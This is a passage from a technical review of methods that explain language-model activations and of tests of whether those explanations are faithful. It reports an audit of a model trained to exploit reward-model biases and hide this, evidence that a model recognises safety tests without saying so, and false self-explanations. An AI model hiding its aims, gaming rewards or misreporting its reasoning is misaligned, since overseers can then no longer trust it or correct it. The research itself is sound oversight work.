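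Li and colleagues then taught the verbalizer the invented facts as well, using a new set of 200 people with at most ten possible answers to each question. The average score rose from 0 to 0.35 for Patchscopes and 0.24 for the trained verbalizer. When they gave this verbalizer activations from an ordinary Llama that had never learned the facts, the scores were 0.37 and 0.27. These are no lower than when the original network had learned the facts, so the correct answers are poor evidence of what that network had learned. Li and colleagues expected a faithful verbalizer to score 0 in this last test, which is too strict because random guesses among at most ten answers would be right at least one time in ten.

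The verbalizers may also have failed completely on invented facts because the activations contained little about those facts in an easily readable form. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the facts directly from the activations of a network that had learned them, and it averaged only about 0.25. If so, the verbalizers' mistake was to answer when they had little to report. The models were also small, with about 8 billion parameters.

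### Activation oracles and the secret word

An *activation oracle* is a verbalizer trained on several kinds of question about activations, so that researchers can ask it whatever they want to know. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model gives clues to a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", but never says it. They then asked an oracle trained only on the ordinary Qwen to name the word.

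When the model was giving clues, the oracle named the exact word 93% of the time. It could have worked out the word from the clues, but it also did well when the researchers had the model produce uninformative text. This is better evidence than the PersonaQA results that a verbalizer can report something absent from the input. The tasks differ, though, because the oracle had also learned the ordinary word "leaf" but had not learned an invented country. Recovery was much weaker for models that Bersia and Gaintseva had trained to refuse all requests for the word.

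Training an oracle on activations from the model it was going to read made it worse at naming the secret word, though one would expect such training to help. For models trained only on the game, the ordinary oracle named the word in 94% of cases, averaged over the five words and all types of prompt. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it in 71% of cases, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret word in only 35%. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model had trouble naming "leaf" but could still name "moon".

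A simple classifier could still identify the word from the oracle's activations, with accuracy well above the one in five expected by chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's extra training from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word rose again. The oracle plausibly learned to disregard the word because it was present in all the training activations but was never the answer to a training question. Whatever the reason, an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the original network doesn't represent it.

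### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method, from the AI company Anthropic, judges a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it.

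A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the original network. The verbalizer *V* receives an activation *h* from one layer and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor *R* is a copy that stops at that layer. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of *h*. The two parts train together to minimise

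$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(V(h))\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as its input and the true activation as its target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement instead, because its output consists of separate words, which can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. In the openly released version, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

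At first the copies produced nonsense because the verbalizer had never seen an activation in place of a word's vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a *warm start*. They gave snippets of text to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it which four or five features a language model would use to predict the next word. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. The autoencoder explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after this stage, and 60 to 80% after joint training. A penalty for moving too far from the earlier style of writing helped keep the descriptions readable.

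This loss, like those of other second models, doesn't reward true explanations. It doesn't require readable text either, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The verbalizer sometimes quotes sentences, but it can't copy the whole input because its descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer.

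A claim in one of these descriptions can come from the activation, from what the verbalizer learned when it was still the original network, or from patterns it learned from Claude's lists.

### Steering with edited descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The model then ended the couplet with "rabbit".

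To find out whether this state affected the rhyme, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrot" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers took the difference:

$$\Delta=R(\text{edited})-R(\text{original})$$

They added a scaled version of Δ to the model's activation only at the line break. When Δ was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The change worked about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

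Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might make a model more likely to write "mouse" in any situation. A second experiment was less open to this objection. The prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, though the description mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions' vectors. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, even though the edit didn't mention any particular answer. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate through the public version of the model.

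### An audit of a model with a hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden behavior was already known. In an earlier project, researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this.

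AI agents had to work out why the model behaved oddly. Agents that could use the autoencoder found the cause without access to the model's training data, while agents with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did no better than agents without one. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and a description called this a known bias of reward models.

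The autoencoder's training text didn't include the invented study, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the study. It might therefore have mentioned reward models for reasons unrelated to the activation, much as the better-informed verbalizer in PersonaQA named invented countries. However, autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and the choice of layer should have mattered less if the idea had come only from the verbalizer's own training. One could settle the question by giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku. It may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the secret which of the two copies reveals it.

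### Which claims are false?

Many claims in the descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another language model extract the descriptions' claims about the input text and check them. For Opus 4.6, the checker accepted about 64% of claims about the text's themes, 28% of claims that named people or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage doesn't mention. Such errors are usually related to the text, which makes them harder to notice.

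Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were true more often. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false one. These differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout the joint training, although the reconstructions improved.

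All these figures cover only claims that anyone can check against the input. They don't measure how often the verbalizer is wrong when it describes a plan or a suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and then confirming any finding by other means.

### Training that began with false descriptions

If good reconstructions required true descriptions, a verbalizer that started with false ones would have to stop producing them to reconstruct well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that tested this in the summer of 2026. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the warm start. For one, Claude listed what Qwen was likely to be using, as in Anthropic's method. For the other, Claude was told to write false statements related to the text.

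| Warm start | Variance explained | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the input text. The autoencoder with the false start reconstructed almost as well as the ordinary one, but only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible. About 21% of the ordinary autoencoder's claims were plausible after the warm start. That share fell by almost two-thirds during joint training, while the reconstructions got better.

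False descriptions can still contain useful information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it invented everything else, and the last word strongly affects the activation. Consistent errors can also be informative. If the verbalizer always describes recipes as books about cooking equipment, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild a recipe's activation from that phrase.

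Joint training did remove useless material. Zhang and Turner had Claude end each list with an irrelevant sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, and it vanished from the descriptions within the first eighth of the training. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it took up space without helping to tell activations apart. Even a false sentence helps with that if it varies with the activation.

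The experiment used a small model and a fifth of Anthropic's usual number of documents. Descriptions for Opus 4.6 contain far more true claims, though its autoencoder explained less of the variance than either of these two. The results show that a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that descriptions are true, but they don't show that the descriptions for Opus 4.6 are mostly false.

### Picking out a state without saying what it does

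Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld explain this result in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* by distinguishing the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that characterises what it does. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If someone replaced the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector, regardless of whether the claim was true.

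Denamganaï gives a short proof of a related point. Suppose the verbalizer applies a code σ that exchanges each possible description for another one, and the reconstructor reverses the code before it does anything else. Then

$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V$$

The reconstructions and the score don't change, but someone who reads the coded descriptions as plain English will now believe different things about the network. The proof shows only that the score can't guarantee that the descriptions are accurate when read this way. It doesn't show that training produces such codes, and the tests with paraphrases suggest that training mostly doesn't.

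Denamganaï also measured how much readers learn from real descriptions of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts, such as what the user had asked for, and up to eight false versions of each that changed one or two claims. A judge, also a language model, had to pick out the true account. Its baseline was its score when given a description of a different conversation. Giving the judge the transcript of the right conversation closed more than 90% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Giving it the autoencoder's description closed about 12% of the gap for Qwen and 25% for Gemma. The same descriptions usually let the judge tell which conversation an account belonged to, so they identified the activation well but supported few finer distinctions, as Šekrst and Geld would expect.

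Those accounts were about the conversation, which a reader can check without an autoencoder. In another test, the models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and Denamganaï reran each question without the hint to see whether the answer changed. A simple classifier could detect from the activation whether the hint had changed the answer, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. This may be partly because the test used only one activation per answer, but a hint's effect on an answer is the sort of fact about a model's processing that people would want a verbalizer to reveal.

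The steering experiments showed that the words "rabbit" and "reward" described something that affected the model's output. Šekrst and Geld respond that editing a word leads the reconstructor to a different activation, which shows only that the word picks out a state. The researchers learned what the state does by changing it and watching the model's answer, without using the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld are right that the support for particular claims about "rabbit" and "reward" comes from steering and not from the score, so the two kinds of evidence don't conflict.

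Steering is also weaker evidence for a description than it may seem. The reconstructor can turn almost any English text into a vector, so an edit could change the model's behaviour even if the original description was wrong. Making the same edit to a deliberately false description would show how often this happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have stronger evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the whole activation at the line break with one rebuilt from the edited description, and the model consistently ended the line with "mouse", so the description must have kept enough of the activation for the model to continue the couplet. The same replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, possibly because its autoencoder read the wrong layer.

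For the reward, Šekrst and Geld point out that the state could be a belief about what the model will gain, a record of the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of answer, and that each would respond to the steering in the same way. They make a similar objection to Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognises a safety test without saying so. The descriptions suggested this in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the figure tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. But a state that represents artificial-sounding prompts would produce the same pattern, whether or not the model concludes that someone is testing it.

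### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Most verbalizers start as copies of the original network, on the assumption that a model can best interpret its own activations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind PersonaQA, tested this assumption in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B that a sparse autoencoder had found. Each model received a feature's direction as a vector in its prompt and learned to produce the feature's existing label.

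The first column of scores below shows how well the descriptions matched the labels of features that the models had not seen in training. The second shows how well descriptions of whole activations predicted which words in other texts would produce similar activations. Both are out of 100.

| Model that writes the description | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
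| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with aligned vectors | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The 70B model did worse than the 8B one, even though it is much more capable. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. They report the same pattern when models had to predict the effects of changing an activation or deleting part of the input.

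But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version with different weights, described the features as well as the original did. The 70B model also improved greatly after the researchers trained a map to align its vectors with the smaller model's. Both results suggest that similar representations, which closely related models share, improve the explanations, rather than self-knowledge in any stronger sense. A model can also reproduce a feature's label without having information about how the network uses the feature.

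Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied the explanations that models give of their own answers in ordinary text. No activations were involved. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other language models then predicted how the same model would judge a similar case that differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

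$$\frac{\mathrm{accuracy}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{accuracy}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{accuracy}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 divided by 0.20, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues also had other models explain the same answers, using only models that had given the same answer. The original model's explanations were more useful, even when the other model was stronger.

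This advantage doesn't require a model to observe its own processing. A model that has learned to treat chest pain as the main sign of heart disease will probably mention chest pain in its explanations and also rely on it in the next case. Another model may reach the same answer because of the patient's age and cite age in its explanation. That explanation would be less useful for predicting the first model's answers, even though neither model had observed its own processing. The test also covers only a model's behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it.

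The experiments differ in what the explaining model receives and in what counts as success:

| Study | What the model receives | Test | Advantage for the closest model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Guo and colleagues | A vector from the network | Match with labels and measured effects | Yes, but relatives do as well on features |
| Mayne and colleagues | The question and the answer | Predictions of similar cases | Yes |
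| Bersia and Gaintseva | Activations from a model with a secret | Naming the secret word | No, matching training made it worse |

Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles all started from the same Qwen model, so their experiment tests the effect of training on a particular model's activations, not the effect of being the same model. It shows that a closer match between a verbalizer and the network it describes can also do harm. This is compatible with the two positive results, because Li, Guo and colleagues trained their models to state the information they later tested, whereas the oracles were never trained to name the secret word.

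Even an explanation from the model itself can be badly wrong. Mayne and colleagues found that 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue towards four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue and explained that when the numbers are equal, it avoids active measures on principle. When the men and women were exchanged, it chose to swerve.

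## How can one test whether the explanation holds for the original network?

Swapping the men and the women was enough to show that GPT-5.2's account of its own choice was false. Other false explanations pass much harder tests. Researchers can compare outputs, check what a random explanation would have scored, change the network's internal states, or try their method on a network whose mechanism they know. These tests are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

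### Agreement on ordinary and unusual inputs

The cheapest test compares the two models on *held-out* inputs, which played no part in training the second model. It can reveal behaviour that the second model lacks, as long as that behaviour is common. If the models agree on all of *n* random cases, the true rate of disagreement *p* could still be as high as the value at which such a run has a 5% chance:

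$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 cases, the limit is 0.3%. For a network that answers a million questions a day, that allows up to 3,000 disagreements a day, which could all affect the same group of people. The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a cross-layer transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function and be badly wrong on other inputs.

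Unusual inputs make a better test if the two explanations being compared predict different outputs for them. When two input features are correlated, changing only one shows which of them the network uses. Weiss and colleagues searched for counterexamples and found errors in networks with perfect test scores.

But as the attack on LIME and SHAP showed, a model may treat strange inputs differently from real ones. To test whether an image classifier relies on wheels, for instance, researchers often delete the wheels from a picture and see whether the classification changes. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Painting the wheels grey may leave traces of them or disturb other concepts, and the result may not look like any real photograph. Filling the gap with realistic content would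 help, but that requires an accurate model of what real images look like.

Even if two models agree on a wide range of unusual inputs, they may still compute their outputs differently. The one-layer formula for two XORs matched the two-step network on every input between −1 and 1, including fractions.

### What would a random explanation score?

A high faithfulness score is weak evidence for an explanation unless a worthless explanation would score lower. Controls that test this include randomised networks, second models retrained from different random initialisations, and text-only baselines for verbalizers. Kumar and Ahuja used random explanations to check the faithfulness measures themselves.

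Their subject is *concept-based explanations* of image classifiers. Such an explanation consists of directions in the network's activation space, each ideally standing for a concept such as a wheel, and a number for how important each concept is to each class. To check it, researchers turn the explanation back into scores for the classes and compare these with the network's own scores. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

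$$\hat{y}_i=\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,c_{ik}$$

Here *c* is how strongly the activation points in the direction of concept *k*, and α is the importance of that concept for class *i*. Kumar and Ahuja use this sum in their measure, SURF. Two earlier measures ignore the importances. They rebuild the activation from the concepts and run the network's final layer on the result. One of them, C-SHAP-Eval, rebuilds the activation with an additional neural network of about a million trained weights.

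Kumar and Ahuja prepared three explanations of a classifier's final layer. The perfect one used the layer's own weights. Another kept the directions but had random importances, and in the last one everything was random. The table gives the share of pictures for which the rebuilt scores favoured the same class as the network:

| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
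| C-SHAP-Eval | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE-Eval | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

C-SHAP-Eval rated the random explanation far above the perfect one. The perfect explanation is the layer itself, so its low score must come from the measure. The additional network probably learned to make up for the random directions, so the score reflected what that network could do rather than how good the explanation was. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the network with a different loss, the score was about 6% for all three. ICE-Eval rated random directions as worse, but couldn't detect random importances because it doesn't use importances.

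In the last row, random importances lowered label agreement by only 2.5 points, so we can learn little from label agreement alone. SURF therefore also measures error by adding up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities and halving the total, which gives 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. With random importances, this error rose from 0 to 0.862.

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven published methods and concluded that none was faithful. On the same classifier, sparse autoencoders did best. Their explanations agreed with the network on 99.2% of pictures but had an error of 0.195 in the probabilities. SURF still compares only outputs, so it measures fidelity, and an explanation that beats a random one may still be wrong. It also works only for the final layer, where the network itself computes a weighted sum and the explanation at least has the right form.

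### Changing Texas to California

Researchers can test an explanation that names an internal step by changing that step and checking whether the results match what the explanation implies. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes the view that explaining something means identifying what made a difference to it, and so being able to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise.

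Anthropic researchers ran such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion to Ameisen and colleagues' paper. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". They then replaced the Texas features with California features inside the original network. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the answer became "Sacramento". If the network had gone straight from Dallas to Austin without representing the state, the swap should not have produced California's capital.

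Researchers can test an explanation by subtracting one feature's vector from the original network's activations, adding another's and letting the remaining layers run as usual. The answer then comes from the original network, not the transcoder. If a feature writes to several layers, such as layers 2 and 3, the network's own layer 3 may already respond to the change in layer 2, so adding the vector at both layers would count the effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance and holding them fixed over a chosen range of layers.

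The result for Dallas is good evidence of an intermediate step, but it doesn't rule out every alternative. The California vector might promote the word "Sacramento" whatever the question. One could test this by making the same swap in a prompt that asks for the state's largest city, since a vector that represents California should then produce "Los Angeles". The network could also have a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside the longer route, and the swap could have been strong enough to override that link.

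A more general limit is that the researchers still changed the second model's units. "Texas" is a direction that the transcoder learned. The swap shows that later layers respond to this direction as they would to information about a state, but the transcoder may have merged several quantities that the network keeps separate. Researchers also can't change a feature that the transcoder doesn't have, so this kind of intervention may miss a step that the transcoder left out. Cutting the link between two layers avoids both problems because the layers belong to the original network.

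### How well the predicted effects matched

Some effects of an intervention are certain in advance. Suppose that in the graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a word more likely. Researchers measure B by applying the transcoder's encoder to the network's activations. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when researchers reduce A and keep the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect on B follows from the weights, so only the later effects on C and on the word's probability test the graph.

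Researchers removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much the activity of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. This correlation compares only rankings and equals 1 if they are identical. Strong influences in the graph therefore usually corresponded to strong effects in the network, but the comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative.

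A stricter test compared whole activations. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the 18-layer language model and in its local replacement model, and compared the resulting changes further on. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 0.4 of the squared length of the true change. An estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.8 can't have an error below

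$$1-0.8^2=0.36$$

even if its length is ideal. As a rough guide, then, the replacement model got the size of the change about right at this point, and most of the error was in its direction. The match got much worse over the following layers, especially in size, and more so for larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the local replacement model holds constant some scaling factors that the original network recalculates.

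The case studies look more successful than these figures, partly because their tests are easier to pass. Researchers usually change a whole group of features and check whether the answer moves in the expected direction. They also choose the range of layers with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so they reverse or multiply the features' activity, which may put the network into states it never normally reaches.

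For the addition problem 36 + 59, the graph had one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The size was still roughly right, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should then have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. Haiku seems to use both paths, but the graph was not precise enough to predict the second answer.

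### Swapping states between two runs

An *interchange intervention* replaces part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. Changing Texas to California is an example if the California activations come from a prompt about a city in California. In a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher named Evan describes the method using a network that adds three numbers, *a* + *b* + *c*. The network might add *a* and *b* first and then add *c*, or it might do something else.

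Suppose researchers want to know what one unit in such a network stores. They run the network on (4, 5, 7) and record the unit's value. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3), where the correct answer is 6, but insert the recorded value. Each hypothesis about the unit leads to a different output:

| What the unit stores | Inserted value | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
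| *a* | 4 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | any | 6 |

If the network outputs 12, the unit behaves like a store for *a* + *b*. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs. If *x* is the input for the main run and *x′* the one that supplies the inserted value, the *interchange intervention accuracy* is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\bigl[\text{network}(x_i;\ h\leftarrow h(x'_i))=\text{algorithm}(x_i;\ v\leftarrow v(x'_i))\bigr]$$

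where *h* is the part of the network's state that they swap and *v* the matching variable in the proposed algorithm.

The theory behind this test is *causal abstraction*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables and interventions on the two match. This means that changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm. This requirement is much stricter than agreement on outputs, and it distinguishes selection sort from merge sort, which produce the same outputs.

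A network may spread *a* + *b* over many units, so that swapping any one of them has little effect. Geiger and colleagues therefore first rewrite the activation in new coordinates, using a reversible function φ called an *alignment map*. They swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back:

$$h_{\text{new}}=\varphi^{-1}\bigl(\text{coordinates of }\varphi(h)\text{, some taken from }\varphi(h')\bigr)$$

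*Distributed alignment search* trains the map φ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. φ is usually linear and does little more than rotate the activation, but it is still a trained model between the explanation and the network, so it can introduce its own errors.

### Many explanations that pass the same test

More than one explanation may pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations.

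The researchers first looked for *circuits*, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when they remove everything else. They found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. For example, a neuron that adds two bits outputs 0, 1 or 2. It can be read as an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "true", or as an AND gate if only 2 does. A reading of a circuit was valid if the values of earlier gates always determined the values of later ones. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

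Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and searched for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, while another checks whether only *a* is 1 and whether only *b* is 1. If both bits are 1, the intermediate answers are both "yes" in the first algorithm and both "no" in the second, so the two can't describe the same steps. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to locate one or the other in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

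Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, but adding more than four functions did not noticeably reduce them further. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

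The totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or different locations, so some may differ only by a neuron that contributes nothing. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training. A language model's vast range of inputs should rule out more explanations, but it also has far more parts in which to find a match. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

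Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest explanation didn't single one out, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected only because it has one more node than another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two equally small explanations that a symmetry of the model maps onto each other, so no criterion that respects the symmetry can favor one. The paper also argues that researchers who believe a network implements one particular algorithm need evidence that singles out that algorithm, even if they are right.

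*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that one circuit can have several correct explanations, because it can be described coarsely or in detail. According to the paper, people must fix the level of detail before they compare explanations. Otherwise any two circuits with the same outputs would have the same explanation, because both fit a description that contains only the input and the output. This is a good answer when explanations differ in detail, but it doesn't resolve the conflict that Méloux and colleagues found. They deliberately held the kind of explanation fixed, and the two algorithms for XOR disagree at the same level of detail.

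### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

A powerful enough alignment map can make even a wrong algorithm pass the test. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for swaps between real inputs. The proof assumes that the inputs can be listed one by one, that different inputs never lead to the same activation, that every possible output can be reached from some activation in each layer, and that the network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

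The XOR network shows how this can happen. Suppose someone claims that the network first checks for *a* without *b*. The four inputs lead to four different activations. An unrestricted map can rewrite each activation as a pair containing the answer to that check and a label for the input. A swap might then combine the answer "yes" with the label for (0, 0). No real input produces this pair, so the map can convert it into any spare activation that makes the network output 1, as the proposed algorithm requires. The map has done the calculation, so the success is not evidence of how the network works.

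Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a complex non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for networks with random weights, which can't do the task.

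In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. With linear maps, the intermediate comparisons were easy to find in the first layers and much harder in the third. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared. A researcher's conclusion about where the network makes the comparisons would therefore have depended on the choice of map.

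But when Sutter and colleagues trained one of the maps on sentences with one set of names, its accuracy on sentences with other names was low. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and finding it may amount to memorising the training cases. Linear maps gave more plausible results, since their accuracy rose roughly as the language model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

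Most researchers already use linear maps. A test restricted to them could still swap positions on the circle of weekdays, because a linear map can pick out a plane as well as a line. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction if there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly. They admit that they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the language model itself did on the task. A high interchange intervention accuracy is therefore convincing only if the map is simple, the test uses new material and the same procedure fails on a random network.

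### Networks with a planted mechanism

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing a method on a network whose mechanism they built themselves. Georg Lange and colleagues did this by hand with five neurons. Tracr, a tool that Evan describes, automates this by translating a short program into the weights of a transformer. If an explanation of that transformer omits or adds a step of the program, the researchers know it is wrong.

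The networks Tracr builds have weights that look very different from those ordinary training produces, and each neuron has a single meaning. A method could do well on such a network and fail on a real language model, where neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders could instead do poorly on a Tracr network and well on a real model, because they are designed to separate the several meanings of a neuron, and each Tracr neuron has only one.

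InterpBench, a collection of 17 small transformers, comes closer to ordinary networks. Its creators trained the weights by gradient descent, but rewarded the networks for following a chosen algorithm. For the network that adds three numbers, the training would combine three goals:

- The network gives the right sum, so (1, 2, 3) leads to 6.
- Swapping the unit assigned to *a* + *b* has the effect that the algorithm requires, which was 12 in the example above.
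- Swapping any part without a role in the algorithm leaves the answer at 6.

The last goal was added because networks trained only on the other two sometimes used parts that were supposed to be idle. Evan suspects that networks can still use these parts if the training swaps only one at a time, since another idle part could do the same job. His version has a 50% chance of swapping each idle part at every step. He also ran several algorithms through the same MLP, hoping to get neurons with more than one meaning, but didn't have time to check whether this worked.

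InterpBench's weights have a distribution similar to that of ordinary networks, but this doesn't show that results carry over to them. Its training forces each step into an assigned place and penalizes duplication. In GPT-2, several attention heads do the same job when choosing the right name, and Evan notes that components can take over when researchers disable others. A method that fails on a planted mechanism has a clear fault, at least for networks of that kind, but a method that succeeds may still fail on a network trained in the ordinary way. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems.

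A planted mechanism may not be the only valid explanation. The training ensures that the chosen algorithm passes the interchange test, but others might pass it too, as Méloux and colleagues found. Making the rest of the network irrelevant leaves fewer places where another algorithm could fit, but it doesn't rule out a different interpretation of the parts that still matter.

### Does the mechanism matter if every prediction is right?

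Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation completely faithful if it leads to the network's output on every possible input. By this definition, merge sort is a completely faithful explanation of a program that uses selection sort. That explanation is sufficient for someone who only wants to know what the program will output.

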